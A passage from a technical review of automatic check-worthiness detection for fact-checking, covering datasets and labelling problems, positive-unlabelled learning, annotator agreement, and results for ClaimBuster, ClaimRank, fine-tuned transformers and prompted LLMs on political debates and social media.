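The difference of more than twenty to one arises mainly because annotators could mark any number of sentences, while a newsroom can check only a few dozen. Politicians may have made more checkable claims in some of these settings than in others, but that can hardly explain so large a difference.

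### What CheckThat! asked for, 2018 to 2026

CheckThat! has supplied much of the field's shared data, and its definition of check-worthiness has changed several times. In 2019, Elsayed and colleagues wrote that systems should "mimic the selection strategies" of FactCheck.org. But the formal task, which was the same in 2018, was to rank sentences by the priority with which they *should* be fact-checked. These goals conflict whenever FactCheck.org overlooks an important claim, and the labels follow FactCheck.org's choices.

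In 2020 the contest added tweets, which systems had to rank by check-worthiness for a given topic. By 2021 it covered tweets in five languages. Journalists at Newtral, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, labelled the Spanish tweets, and annotators labelled the others. By then, the labels for debates were based on PolitiFact's choices instead of FactCheck.org's. The 2023 contest included tweets with images. *HINTSOFTRUTH*, a 2025 paper by Van der Meer, Korshunov and colleagues, summarises that contest's definition of check-worthiness as two questions, whether the text contains a verifiable factual claim and whether that claim is potentially harmful, urgent and up to date.

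A higher score in a later year is therefore not necessarily progress, because a system that predicts FactCheck.org's choices performs a different task from one that predicts whether three annotators will find a tweet harmful.

Check-worthiness still appears in the title of the 2024 CheckThat! overview, but the 2025 title lists subjectivity, fact-checking, claim normalisation and retrieval instead. In *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) set three tasks, none of them on check-worthiness: finding the scientific paper behind a social media post, checking claims about numbers and dates, and writing full fact-checking articles. They still describe check-worthiness as the first step of fact-checking and write that experts have repeatedly stressed its importance, but they give no reason for leaving it out.

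### Why an unchecked sentence is not a negative example

In editor-trace data, every sentence that nobody checked counts as "not check-worthy", even if fact-checkers simply had no time for it.

FactCheck.org's procedure leaves other deserving claims unlabelled. According to Allein and Moens, its staff first ask the speaker for evidence when a factual statement seems doubtful, and they usually publish nothing if the evidence holds up. The claim is then marked the same way in the data as a greeting, even though an editor picked it out and a journalist spent time on it. Labels from FactCheck.org therefore favour claims that turned out to be wrong or poorly supported.

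The 2021 debate data give a rough idea of how many positives may be missing. Nakov and colleagues acknowledged that PolitiFact checks only a few claims per debate, so their data contained many false negatives. For the test debates, they searched the transcripts by hand, with help from a search tool, for sentences containing claims that fact-checkers had already checked. In the test data, 5.6% of sentences are positive, compared with 1.0% in the training data, which were not searched this way. The debates differ, so the search may not account for the whole increase. It also could not find claims that nobody had checked.

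False negatives in the labels push the software during training to give low scores to sentences that deserve high ones. During testing, they make good suggestions count as mistakes.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

In *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection as Positive Unlabelled Learning*, Wright and Augenstein (2020) tried to correct for check-worthy sentences that had not been labelled as such. Positive-unlabelled learning treats a positive label as reliable and a missing label as uninformative. It then estimates how likely each unlabelled sentence is to be a missed positive.

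Let y = 1 mean that a sentence is check-worthy, and s = 1 that it has a positive label. An ordinary classifier f(x) first learns to estimate p(s = 1 | x), the chance that sentence x has a label. The method also needs c, the share of all check-worthy sentences that have one:

c = p(s = 1 | y = 1)

In practice, c is the average of f(x) over known positives that were kept out of training. If the labelled sentences are a random selection of the check-worthy ones, then

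p(s = 1 | x) = c × p(y = 1 | x)

and the chance that an unlabelled sentence is check-worthy is

w(x) = p(y = 1 | x, s = 0) = ((1 − c) / c) × (f(x) / (1 − f(x)))

Suppose a debate archive contains 100 very similar sentences about unemployment, and fact-checkers checked 30 of them, so f(x) = 0.3. Suppose also that fact-checkers check 40% of all check-worthy sentences, so c = 0.4. The 30 checked sentences should then be 40% of the check-worthy ones, so there should be 75 check-worthy sentences in total. That leaves 45 check-worthy sentences among the 70 that nobody checked, or 64%. The formula gives the same answer: (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.3 / 0.7) = 0.64.

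A second classifier then trains on each unlabelled sentence twice, once as a positive example with a weight of 0.64 and once as a negative example with a weight of 0.36. Wright and Augenstein's own variant converts the unlabelled sentences most likely to be check-worthy into full positives. If 40 sentences in 1,000 have labels and the positive weights of the other 960 add up to 60, the method estimates that 100 are check-worthy. It relabels the 60 with the highest weights as positive and still uses each of the others twice.

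The conversion method slightly raised average F1 on two kinds of data, from 0.81 to 0.82 on Wikipedia sentences that may need a citation and from 0.65 to 0.67 on tweets that may contain rumours. On political speeches, where the labels came from fact-checkers' choices, it lowered mean average precision from 0.33 to 0.27, and the standard method lowered it to 0.19.

One likely cause is the assumption of random selection. Wright and Augenstein argue that when several annotators each mark the claims that seem clear-cut to them, the combined result is close to a random sample. This seems unlikely for newsrooms, which tend to prefer prominent speakers and doubtful claims. If fact-checkers checked 70% of the deserving statistics but only 10% of the deserving quotations, for an overall rate of 40%, a quotation that certainly deserves a check would have f(x) = 0.1, and the formula would give it a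 weight of only 0.17. The correction therefore does much less for the kinds of claim that editors neglect than for those they already favour.

The test may also have been unfair. The labels on the test speeches had the same gaps as those on the training speeches, so a system that correctly moved an unchecked claim up the list would have scored lower. A fall in average precision could mean that the method failed, that it found claims the fact-checkers had missed, or both.

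Wright and Augenstein looked for missed positives by having two experts relabel the 100 statements that the conversion models ranked highest in each dataset. Of the statements the experts marked as check-worthy, only about a third in the political speeches had a positive label in the original data, compared with more than 80% for Wikipedia and Twitter. In one speech, the statement that new unemployment claims were near their lowest in almost half a century was labelled positive, while the statement that the unemployment rate was the lowest in "so many decades" was labelled negative. But the experts used a broad definition, "an assertion about the world that is checkable", which doesn't take importance into account. Some of the extra statements were probably verifiable claims that an editor would have been right to skip.

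Van der Meer and colleagues avoided unchecked claims by taking their negatives from other sources. Their HintsOfTruth dataset contains 27,000 pairs of text and image, some produced by generative models. Among the 12,277 real pairs, the positives come from fact-checking articles and the negatives from collections of photo captions and Reddit posts. One positive reads "photograph shows a tsunami 1/2 second before it struck the island of Sumatra", while one negative describes a man in a black hat taking a picture on a street.

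Hardly anyone would want a photo caption about a man in a hat checked, so few captions should be wrongly labelled as not worth checking. But software can score well by distinguishing a fact-checker's summary from a photo caption, which doesn't help an editor choose between two rumours. Van der Meer and colleagues found that the text-only models they tested mainly identified content that did not look like a claim. They did not have people check the labels or the models' predictions.

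### How far annotators agree

Annotators can say "no" explicitly, which solves the problem of missing negatives, but they often disagree. The clearest evidence comes from *TrClaim-19*, for which Kartal and Kutlu (2020) took 765 claims checked by two Turkish fact-checking organisations and searched 225 million tweets for up to three similar tweets per claim. Three people then judged each of the resulting 2,287 tweets. They were not fact-checkers, and their backgrounds included law, dentistry and history.

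Annotators agreed little on check-worthiness (kappa 0.23). They agreed much more on whether a tweet was relevant to the original claim (0.61), so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low agreement. The search had removed most of the easy negatives, such as greetings, which probably lowered agreement.

The annotators often disagreed with professionals too. In 974 cases a tweet was relevant to a claim that fact-checkers had chosen, but in 345 of these most annotators said the tweet was not check-worthy, even though they knew about the earlier check. They rejected 40% of the tweets relevant to claims chosen by Doğruluk Payı, which checks politicians, and 29% of those relevant to claims chosen by Teyit, which concentrates on social media. All three annotators wanted to check a claim about youth unemployment, and none wanted to check one about high-tech products' share of manufacturing. Kartal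 and Kutlu suggest that this may be because the annotators were young.

Even when annotators agreed, their reasons could differ. All three marked a tweet about rising charges for medicines as check-worthy, one because of health, one because of politics and one because of its effect on society. Kartal and Kutlu recommend replacing yes-or-no labels with grades, such as the number of annotators out of three who said yes. This would distinguish claims that all three marked as check-worthy from those that only two did.

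More recently, *When Hate Meets Facts* (Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin, 2026) used an LLM alongside human experts to label 1,615 claims from messages on a white supremacist forum, using ClaimBuster's three classes. One expert and the LLM labelled every claim, and any label they agreed on was final. If they disagreed, or if the LLM gave three different answers in three attempts, a second expert chose the final label without knowing which suggestion came from the LLM.

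The second expert had to decide 754 claims, 47% of the total, and agreed with the first expert on 78% of them and with the LLM on 18%. Ocampo and colleagues also had three experts label every claim, with a fourth to break ties. The two sets of final labels agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.80, and the LLM method needed about half as many human judgements.

That kappa probably overstates how well the method works, because the first expert's labels went into both sets. About 90% of the final labels in the LLM version are that expert's original answers. If the expert and the LLM made the same mistake, nobody else checked the claim. The results support using an LLM to decide which labels need a second opinion, but they are weak evidence that it can replace an annotator.

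The table compares agreement across these studies. All the figures are versions of kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can handle more than two judges.

| Judges and material | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, Turkish tweets (Kartal and Kutlu) | Is it check-worthy? | 0.23 |
| Volunteers, British television (Konstantinovskiy and colleagues) | Which of seven types is it? | 0.46 |
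| The same volunteers | Is it one of the four types counted as claims? | 0.53 |
| The same volunteers, without predictions and personal experience | Is it a claim about a quantity? | 0.70 |
| Experts, forum messages (Ocampo and colleagues) | Which of ClaimBuster's three classes is it? | 0.54 |
| The same experts | Is it check-worthy? | 0.57 |

The materials differ too much for a strict ranking, but the volunteers' results show how much agreement depends on the question. They agreed most when the wording almost settled the answer, as with claims about quantities, which usually contain a number. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues still chose the broader definition, despite its lower agreement, because fact-checkers did not want to miss important claims. The experts' results suggest that shared training and strict guidelines help with check-worthiness, although agreement of 0.57 still leaves plenty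 of disagreement.

### Whether check-worthiness can be defined

Allein and Moens conclude that the concept of check-worthiness is itself the problem. Fact-checkers do not share a definition of it, so labels taken from different organisations record different things. FactCheck.org looks for factual statements that may be false and follows the election calendar, while Snopes follows what its readers ask about. Merging their choices into one "check-worthy" class hides these differences.

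Fact-checkers say they check objective statements, but an automatic tool rated 46% of the check-worthy sentences in the 2018 CheckThat! data as highly objective, compared with 52% of the others. Numbers distinguished the two groups better, appearing in nearly a third of the check-worthy sentences and about a tenth of the rest. In the 2019 data, Trump spoke 44% of the sentences but 69% of the check-worthy ones. Software trained on these labels could learn to favour his vocabulary, which would be of little use in another country or decade.

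Allein and Moens propose defining a check-worthy claim as one whose worth and need for verification depend on time, place and context, whether or not the reader suspects it is false. The last part usefully corrects labels that favour false claims. But the definition does not say what "worth" means, so two careful annotators could still apply it differently.

They also argue that check-worthiness is too subjective for software to approach objectively, and suggest filtering by speculation, rumour or topic instead. Their evidence is a good reason not to treat any one set of labels as the general standard. It is a weaker objection to a system that predicts what a particular newsroom will check, because what the newsroom checks is a matter of fact even if its reasons are subjective. Fact-checkers using the other filters would still have to choose among claims, since a topic filter might return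 200 about health on a day when a team can check three.

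## How a system turns a sentence into a score

Once developers have labels, they need a method that scores unlabelled sentences sensibly. In 2017 ClaimBuster did this by counting words, verbs and numbers. The newest systems depend much less on such hand-picked signals, but some of ClaimBuster's mistakes have been hard to eliminate.

### Counting words, verbs and numbers

ClaimBuster converts each sentence into 6,615 numbers, known as features. Most of them show which words the sentence contains, with more weight given to rare ones. The others measure the sentence's length, its sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1, how many words it has of each part of speech, and how many names it has of each kind, such as names of people. In an example from Hassan and colleagues, a candidate recalled a budget surplus "when President Bush came into office" and a national debt of "a little over five trillion".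 That sentence has 21 words, three past-tense verbs, two number words, one person's name and a sentiment of −0.85.

A support vector machine then combines the features. During training it looks for the boundary that best separates the check-worthy sentences from all the others, with as wide a gap as possible on either side. In the simplest version, a new sentence x gets a raw score

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

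where each numbered x is a feature, each w is the weight that training has given that feature, and b is a constant. The raw score is positive on the check-worthy side of the boundary and negative on the other, and it grows with distance from the boundary.

A raw score of 1.3 means little on its own. ClaimBuster therefore uses Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to labelled examples:

P(check-worthy | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(A·f(x) + B))

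Training sets A and B so that the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. If A were −2 and B were 0.5, a sentence exactly on the boundary would get a probability of 0.38, and one with a raw score of 1 would get 0.82. A is normally negative, so a higher raw score gives a higher probability, and Platt scaling doesn't change the order of the list.

Past-tense verbs were the strongest single signal, and numbers came second. In the labelled debates, 45% of check-worthy sentences contained a number, against 6% of non-factual ones. But a version that used only words did almost as well as the full one, with an F1 of 0.694 for check-worthy sentences instead of 0.695, probably because words such as "was" and "million" carry most of the same information.

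Hassan and colleagues tested the system by repeatedly training it on three quarters of the data and scoring the remaining quarter. The system found 67% of all the check-worthy sentences, and 72% of the sentences it classed as check-worthy were in fact check-worthy. It typically erred by misjudging importance, and recognised only 24% of the unimportant factual claims. The team's examples of such claims include "Two days ago we ate lunch at a restaurant", which has a number and a past-tense verb.

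Filtering out opinions would not have reliably separated check-worthy sentences from the rest. When Hassan and colleagues tried an existing program that labels sentences as subjective or objective, it labeled 574 of 731 non-factual sentences as objective and 44 of 238 check-worthy ones as subjective.

ClaimBuster did better as a ranking than as a yes-or-no classifier, at least on debates:

| Top k | Precision, past debates | Precision, political tweets |
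|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 0.68 | 0.07 |

Only 39 of the 1,000 tweets were check-worthy, but that was more than enough to fill the top ten places in ClaimBuster's ranking. Only half of its top ten were check-worthy, so the change of material must have mattered too. Even so, a person who read the 200 tweets it ranked highest would have found 29 of the 39.

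### Adding the surrounding sentences

ClaimBuster scores each sentence by itself, which makes a reply such as Trump's "I did not" almost impossible to judge.

*ClaimRank* (Jaradat, Gencheva and colleagues, 2018) keeps most of ClaimBuster's features and adds features about context from earlier work, such as the sentence's position in the debate and in the speaker's turn, its topic, and how it relates to the sentences next to it, for example by contrast. The system also uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. They let the software apply some of what it learned from sentences about "jobs" to a sentence about "employment".

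ClaimRank passes the features through a small neural network. Each of the 200 units in its first layer takes a weighted sum of all the features and replaces any negative result with zero. A second layer of 50 units does the same with the outputs of the first. A final unit converts the second layer's outputs into a single number between 0 and 1, and the system sorts the sentences by that number. The layers let the network combine features, so a short denial can score higher after an accusation than on its own.

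Jaradat and colleagues removed some of this context from the public version. They dropped the speaker's name so that the system could handle any text, and the relations between sentences because they had no tool for finding them in Arabic. When they tested this version on two debates, it performed almost as well in Arabic translation as in English. Its mean average precision against fact-checkers' choices was 0.30 in Arabic and 0.32 in English, compared with 0.16 for a random order.

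ClaimRank can imitate the choices of any one of the nine outlets that checked the 2016 debates. Vasileva and colleagues trained a single network on all nine. The outlets share its first layer, which has 300 units. The network then splits into ten branches. Nine of them each have a layer and an output for one outlet, and the tenth predicts whether any outlet would check the sentence. When the network gets an outlet's choice wrong in training, the correction changes both that outlet's layer and the shared one. Predictions for an outlet with few checked sentences can therefore improve through what the network has learned from the other eight.

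This helped with most outlets, though not *The New York Times*, and the average gain was small. It also introduced errors. The network predicted that the *Chicago Tribune* would check Trump's one-word reply "Wrong", which four other outlets checked but the *Tribune* did not. It gave a high score to "I never met Putin", which none of the nine outlets checked. Vasileva and colleagues attributed this to the name and the negation, both of which often appear in check-worthy claims.

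The researchers also removed one group of features at a time to see which mattered. Removing word embeddings lowered average precision by a quarter, more than removing any other group. But a network that used only embeddings did less than half as well as one with all the features, so at that stage people still had to work out which signals might matter.

### Fine-tuned language models

Models such as BERT made much of that work unnecessary. Such a model first learns to predict missing words in a huge collection of text, without any check-worthiness labels. It splits a sentence into words and parts of words, represents each as a list of numbers, and adjusts each list over many layers according to the rest of the sentence. The word "rate" therefore gets different numbers in "the unemployment rate" and "at any rate". To fine-tune the model, developers add a small output layer that turns the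 numbers for the whole sentence into a score, then train the whole model on their own labels.

Fine-tuning works poorly with very few positive examples. Kartal, Kutlu and Guvenen (2020), in *Too Many Claims to Fact-Check*, compared methods on data from two CheckThat! contests. The 2018 training data had only 90 check-worthy sentences, and BERT scored lower (average precision 0.19) than a simple method that averaged the embeddings of a sentence's words (0.21). With 433 check-worthy sentences in 2019, BERT scored higher (0.17 against 0.14). The test data also changed, so the number of examples may not fully explain the reversal.

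Kartal and colleagues got their best results by combining BERT's score with other features, including a list of 66 words associated with check-worthy claims and 11 controversial topics. Their system made mistakes similar to ClaimBuster's. One of its highest-ranked wrong suggestions was Clinton's forecast that Trump's plan "will cost us jobs and possibly lead to another Great Recession", which nobody could check at the time. Another was a fragment without a verb, which probably ranked high because it contained the word "jobs". A feature for verb tense should have caught the forecast, but adding it lowered average precision on the 2018 data, so the team left it out.

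*MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test. Its dataset has 123,722 texts covering 16 languages and seven topics, and half of the texts are check-worthy. About half are "noisy", such as social media posts, and the rest are "structured", meaning formal and well edited. Hyben and colleagues fine-tuned three models and compared them with 15 LLMs that received instructions but no examples.

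| Model | All texts | Noisy | Structured | Four new languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa, fine-tuned | 92% | 88% | 97% | 87% |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | 92% | 87% | 97% | 81% |
| LESA, an older design, fine-tuned | 79% | 70% | 88% | 73% |
| Nemotron-4 340B, the best LLM | 79% | – | – | – |

These are shares of correct answers, and random guessing would get 50%. The LLMs dated from 2024 and early 2025, and their results depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4.1 got 73% with a simple prompt and 65% when told to reason step by step, while the same change raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's score from 59% to 75%.

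The way Hyben and colleagues built their dataset probably exaggerates the advantage of fine-tuning. The structured check-worthy texts come from fact-checking articles, and the structured negatives are Wikipedia sentences, which the team treated as common knowledge. A fine-tuned model can learn to distinguish the two sources by style. An LLM given only written instructions has no basis for classifying a Wikipedia sentence about a dangerous virus as not worth checking. The HintsOfTruth dataset has the same weakness.

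The noisy texts have a similar problem. The team had no noisy negatives for 11 of the 16 languages, so it used machine translations from English, while most of the positives were original posts. A model might do well by spotting translated text. The results by language fit this explanation. The fine-tuned models got 96% to 98% right in Portuguese, French and German, where the noisy negatives are translations, and about 80% in Arabic, where they are original. Hyben and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how languages express claims, which may also play a part.

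Even if the 88% for noisy texts is accurate, the model would raise many false alarms in a real stream of posts, where few are check-worthy. Suppose it makes errors equally often on check-worthy and other posts, and 39 posts in 1,000 are check-worthy, as in ClaimBuster's tweets. It would catch about 34 of them and raise about 120 false alarms, so only 22% of the posts it flagged would be check-worthy. Hyben and colleagues deliberately balanced the data to make models easier to compare. The fine-tuned models' typical errors were missing sarcastic or indirect claims in noisy text and flagging trivial facts in formal text, which is again a problem of judging importance.

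### New languages and new topics

Newsrooms often need to rank claims on subjects that were not in the training data. The four new languages in MultiCW test only how a model handles new languages, because their mix of topics, mostly health and politics, is much the same as in the training data. The drop from 92% to 87% is modest for a model that has seen no labelled examples in Italian, Dutch, Macedonian or Burmese. But again, many of the noisy negatives were translations, this time of sentences from American debates.

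In *Is checkworthiness generalizable?*, Nenno (2024) trained nine kinds of model, from simple classifiers to fine-tuned transformers, on one check-worthiness dataset at a time and tested them on the others. Models trained on ClaimBuster's data had an average F1 of 0.69 on held-out sentences from the same source and 0.42 on the other datasets. Those trained on COVID-19 tweets from the 2022 CheckThat! contest fell from 0.55 to 0.26, slightly below random guessing. Only the models trained on ClaimBuster's data clearly beat random guessing on other datasets.

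These results are bad, but they may overstate the problem for anyone who wants a ranked list. F1 depends on a cut-off, and a model trained on data where 1% of sentences are check-worthy will rarely score a sentence above 0.5. Its F1 will then be close to zero even if it ranks the best claims at the top. Random guessing flags half of all sentences, so it always finds some of those claims. The models trained on the 2021 contest's debates had an average F1 of 0.02 even on their own kind of data. Nenno would have needed a measure such as average precision to find out whether their rankings transferred.

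Differences in labeling also account for part of the loss. Nenno found about 2,700 sentences that appeared in both ClaimBuster's data and the 2019 contest's data, and only 76% of them had the same label in both. That agreement rate is roughly what one would expect if ClaimBuster's participants marked a quarter of the sentences as check-worthy and fact-checkers had checked hardly any. A model that reproduced ClaimBuster's labels perfectly would still be marked wrong on about a quarter of those sentences against the contest's labels. Nenno, like Allein and Moens, blames inconsistent definitions, but he acknowledges that he could not fully separate their effect from that of new subject matter.

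A system's good result on somebody else's data is weak evidence that it will do well on a newsroom's own. The easiest precaution is to label a few hundred sentences from the newsroom's usual sources and check where the system ranks them.

### Asking a large language model

With an LLM, developers can change the definition of check-worthiness by rewriting the instructions instead of collecting thousands of new labels. Majer and Šnajder (2024) tested this approach in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* by turning the guidelines given to human annotators for five datasets into prompts at four levels of detail. The table compares the F1 scores of GPT-4 Turbo and a fine-tuned BERT on three of the datasets.

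| Instructions | US debates (ClaimBuster) | COVID-19 tweets | Environmental claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare question: is there a check-worthy claim? | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| The task and the possible labels | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| The same, with explanations | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| The same, with examples | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, no prompt | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

Including a definition clearly improved the results, but longer instructions did not always help. On environmental claims, where the annotators had been looking for misleading "green" marketing, each level of detail added after the first made the results worse.

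Adding context also had mixed effects. When Majer and Šnajder added the four preceding sentences to the most detailed debate prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.87, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 0.86 to 0.53. Information about the speaker lowered scores less, and it helped the small open model Llama 3 8B with some prompts. These results seem to conflict with those of the earlier systems that benefited from context. One possible reason is that ClaimBuster's labels seldom depended on context, since participants opened the preceding sentences only about 14% of the time.

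Majer and Šnajder ranked sentences using the probabilities behind an LLM's yes-or-no answers. An LLM produces text one piece at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.7 as the answer to "Is this check-worthy?", the sentence's score is 0.7. GPT-4 Turbo's rankings had an average precision of 0.95 on the debates, 0.77 on environmental claims and 0.55 on the tweets. In all three, at least nine of the top ten sentences were correctly identified as check-worthy.

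They also measured calibration using expected calibration error, which groups sentences with similar scores and compares each group's average score with the share that are check-worthy. If 100 sentences have an average score of 0.8 but only 60 are check-worthy, the gap for that group is 0.2. The expected calibration error is the average gap over all groups, weighted by their size. The prompts with the highest F1 were usually also the best calibrated, so a developer who picks a prompt for its F1 will often get reasonable probabilities as well.

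The debate results probably overstate how well the models perform. The test used the 1,032 sentences on which ClaimBuster's three experts had all agreed, which leaves out the difficult cases. The dataset may also have been in the GPT models' training data, because it had been public for years. Majer and Šnajder raised this possibility after noticing that Llama performed about as well as the GPT models on the other datasets but not on this one.

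On the debates and the tweets, every sentence that all three LLMs misclassified at every level of detail was a false alarm. ClaimBuster's experts had not considered one of these sentences check-worthy, a call to "end this fiasco in Central America" that also blamed the policy for increasing Soviet influence. Flagging it is understandable, and some fact-checkers might do the same.

Prompting saves the work of labelling training data, but somebody still has to check the results. *WildClaims* (2025) applied Majer and Šnajder's prompts to factual claims from people's conversations with chatbots, and labelled 200 claims by hand to check the output.

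### Newer models on the 2016 debates

In *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, Amatya, Venktesh and Setty (2026) tested much newer LLMs on 2,740 sentences from the 2016 presidential debates, using ClaimBuster's labels. They also tested a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-Large model that the fact-checking start-up Factiverse uses in its product. Amatya and Setty work for Factiverse, so they had an interest in how its model performed.

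The prompt describes six levels of check-worthiness, from "high-stakes, society-level" claims to statements that are not check-worthy at all, and gives one example of each. The LLM then writes a score between 0 and 1 and a short justification. This works with any LLM, including those whose providers do not reveal the underlying probabilities. But the single score combines how check-worthy a sentence is with how sure the model is about it, so 0.5 could mean a claim of middling importance or a sentence that the model could not classify.

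The main measure was weighted F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for check-worthy sentences and for all others, weighted by the number of sentences in each group. GPT-5.2 scored 0.843, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.832 and the company's model scored 0.789. These scores look better than they are, because about three quarters of the sentences were not check-worthy, and a program that flagged nothing would have scored about 0.62.

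The F1 for check-worthy sentences alone is more informative, and it can be compared with earlier results on ClaimBuster's data:

| System | Test sentences | F1, check-worthy sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (Hassan and colleagues) | Debates from 1960 to 2012 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuned BERT (Majer and Šnajder) | Only those on which three experts agreed | 0.94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Majer and Šnajder) | The same | 0.93 |
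| Factiverse's fine-tuned model (Amatya and colleagues) | 2016 debates | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Amatya and colleagues) | The same | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 (Amatya and colleagues) | The same | 0.69 |

GPT-5.2 is far more capable than GPT-4 Turbo, so its lower score must be due mostly to the test. The 2016 sentences include borderline cases that the experts' set leaves out. GPT-4 Turbo also had ClaimBuster's guidelines in its prompt, whereas GPT-5.2 applied the company's criteria but was scored against labels based on ClaimBuster's. The support vector machine was trained on thousands of ClaimBuster's labels, which helps to explain how a method from 2017 could match GPT-5.2. A high score here depends largely on familiarity with one group of annotators' judgments, which general ability can't replace.

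In this test the LLMs beat the fine-tuned model, the reverse of the result in MultiCW. These LLMs were newer and were given six examples. The debate sentences also all came from one kind of source, so a fine-tuned model could not gain by recognising a text's source. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are no longer the newest models, but nobody seems to have published a similar test of their successors.

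### Correcting scores with labelled examples

Running a large LLM on every incoming sentence was too slow and expensive for the start-up, and small models made large, systematic errors. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, classed 66% of the debate sentences as check-worthy when only 26% were. Amatya and colleagues therefore looked for a way to correct a model's scores without retraining it.

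Their method needs a stock of labelled sentences that the model has also scored. For the 2016 debates they used 1,314 sentences from the 2012 debates. When a new sentence comes in, the software finds the k labelled sentences closest to it in meaning, works out how far the model's score was from the label on each, and adds the average difference to the new score:

corrected score = score + average of (label − score) over the k nearest labelled sentences

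Suppose the model gives a new sentence 0.80, and its three nearest neighbours look like this:

| Neighbour | Model's score | Label | Label − score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Third | 0.9 | 1 | +0.1 |

The average difference is −1.4 / 3, or −0.47, so the corrected score is 0.80 − 0.47 = 0.33. With a cut-off of 0.5, the sentence changes from check-worthy to not check-worthy.

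The same formula can be written another way:

corrected score = share of neighbours labelled check-worthy + (score − neighbours' average score)

In the example, one neighbour in three is check-worthy and the model's score for the new sentence equals the neighbours' average, so the result is 1/3 + 0. The model's score affects the result only when it differs from that average.

This helps to explain the largest improvement in the results. Gemma 3 270M, a tiny model that flagged nearly every sentence, went from a weighted F1 of 0.11 to 0.72 with ten neighbours. Averaging the neighbours' labels without using the model gave 0.70. Gemma 3 4B, also a cheap model, rose from 0.57 to 0.76, a larger margin over the labels alone, which gave 0.71. Its score was still well below GPT-5.2's 0.84.

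Large models gained little on the debates. With ten neighbours, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.832 to 0.858 and GPT-5.2 from 0.843 to 0.846, but with three neighbours both got worse. Their gains were larger on 317 English texts from the 2024 CheckThat! contest, up to about 0.04 each. Factiverse's own model improved from 0.789 to 0.820 on the debates with ten neighbours. That last figure needs some caution because, as Amatya and colleagues describe the calculation, when the model rejects a sentence, the formula uses the probability that the sentence is *not* check-worthy. Taken literally, this would give a confident rejection a high score.

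The method fails when the neighbours are misleading. Gemma 3 4B gave 0.70 to "But the Middle East still controls a lot of the prices", which the annotators considered check-worthy, and the correction lowered it to −0.03. The correction also raised an unimportant claim, "I was in the Senate before I became secretary of state", from 0.60 to 1.03. Sentences can be close in meaning but differ in importance, so it is still difficult to tell important claims from trivial ones. The corrected scores can also fall below 0 or above 1, so they are not probabilities.

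Amatya and colleagues also calculated a 95% confidence interval for each corrected score. These intervals should contain the true label about 95% of the time, but averaged over the models, they did so only 47% to 69% of the time, depending on the dataset and the number of neighbours. For check-worthy debate sentences with ten neighbours, the figure was 33%.

The formula for the intervals is probably the main reason. It measures how precisely the neighbours' *average* error is known, so the intervals narrow as neighbours are added, but the label of a single sentence is still either 0 or 1. In the example above, the interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.89, so it contains the label 0 but not 1. With ten neighbours and the same spread of errors, it would be a little over half as wide and would miss the label more often, which matches the results. Amatya and colleagues advise using the intervals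 only to compare how uncertain different scores are.

Amatya and colleagues refer to calibration in their title, but their results measure classification. They do not report whether about 70% of sentences with a corrected score of 0.7 are check-worthy, and they leave a comparison with Platt scaling to future work. Platt scaling keeps the order of a ranked list, while the neighbour correction can move a sentence from the top to the bottom. This could help an editor whose software keeps putting the same kind of trivial claim first, but without a measure such as precision at k, it is unclear whether the top of the list gets better or worse.

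## How closely the rankings match editors' choices

Researchers have tested rankings against editors' choices mainly by scoring old transcripts and looking up which sentences newsrooms checked. The sentences that editors chose usually score well above average, but they are so rare that any given newsroom checked only a minority of the sentences near the top of a list. Almost all of this evidence comes from American debates and speeches between 2015 and 2019, and from systems built before 2021.

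### ClaimBuster and the primary debates

Hassan and colleagues ran ClaimBuster on the transcripts of 21 Republican and Democratic presidential primary debates held from August 2015 to April 2016, leaving out the moderators' sentences. They then collected the 224 verdicts that CNN had published on the same debates and the 118 from PolitiFact. They chose these outlets because both rate true claims as well as false ones, whereas FactCheck.org concentrates on false and misleading claims.

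The sentences CNN checked had an average score of 0.433, and those PolitiFact checked averaged 0.438. In both comparisons, the remaining sentences averaged 0.258. Differences this large would almost never arise by chance. But with this many sentences, a much smaller difference would also have been statistically significant, so significance is a poor measure of how useful the list would be.

The averages don't show how many checked sentences came near the top, but other figures in the paper allow a rough estimate. The estimates that follow are not Hassan and colleagues' own. They reported that 776 Republican sentences scored above 0.5, which was 5.06% of the party's total, as did 484 Democratic sentences, or 6.73%. That implies about 22,500 candidate sentences altogether. The paper also gives t-values, which express the difference between two averages as a multiple of its standard error. If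 each verdict corresponds to one sentence, the gap between checked and unchecked sentences is

gap in standard deviations = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

For CNN, t is 21.1, n₁ is 224 and n₂ is about 22,300, so the gap is about 1.4 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, a random checked sentence would score higher than a random unchecked one about 84% of the time.

| | CNN | PolitiFact |
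|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 224 | 118 |
| Share of candidates' sentences (estimate) | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Gap in standard deviations (estimate) | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Chance that a checked sentence outscores an unchecked one (estimate) | 84% | 86% |
| Highest possible share of the 1,260 sentences scoring above 0.5 | 18% | 9% |

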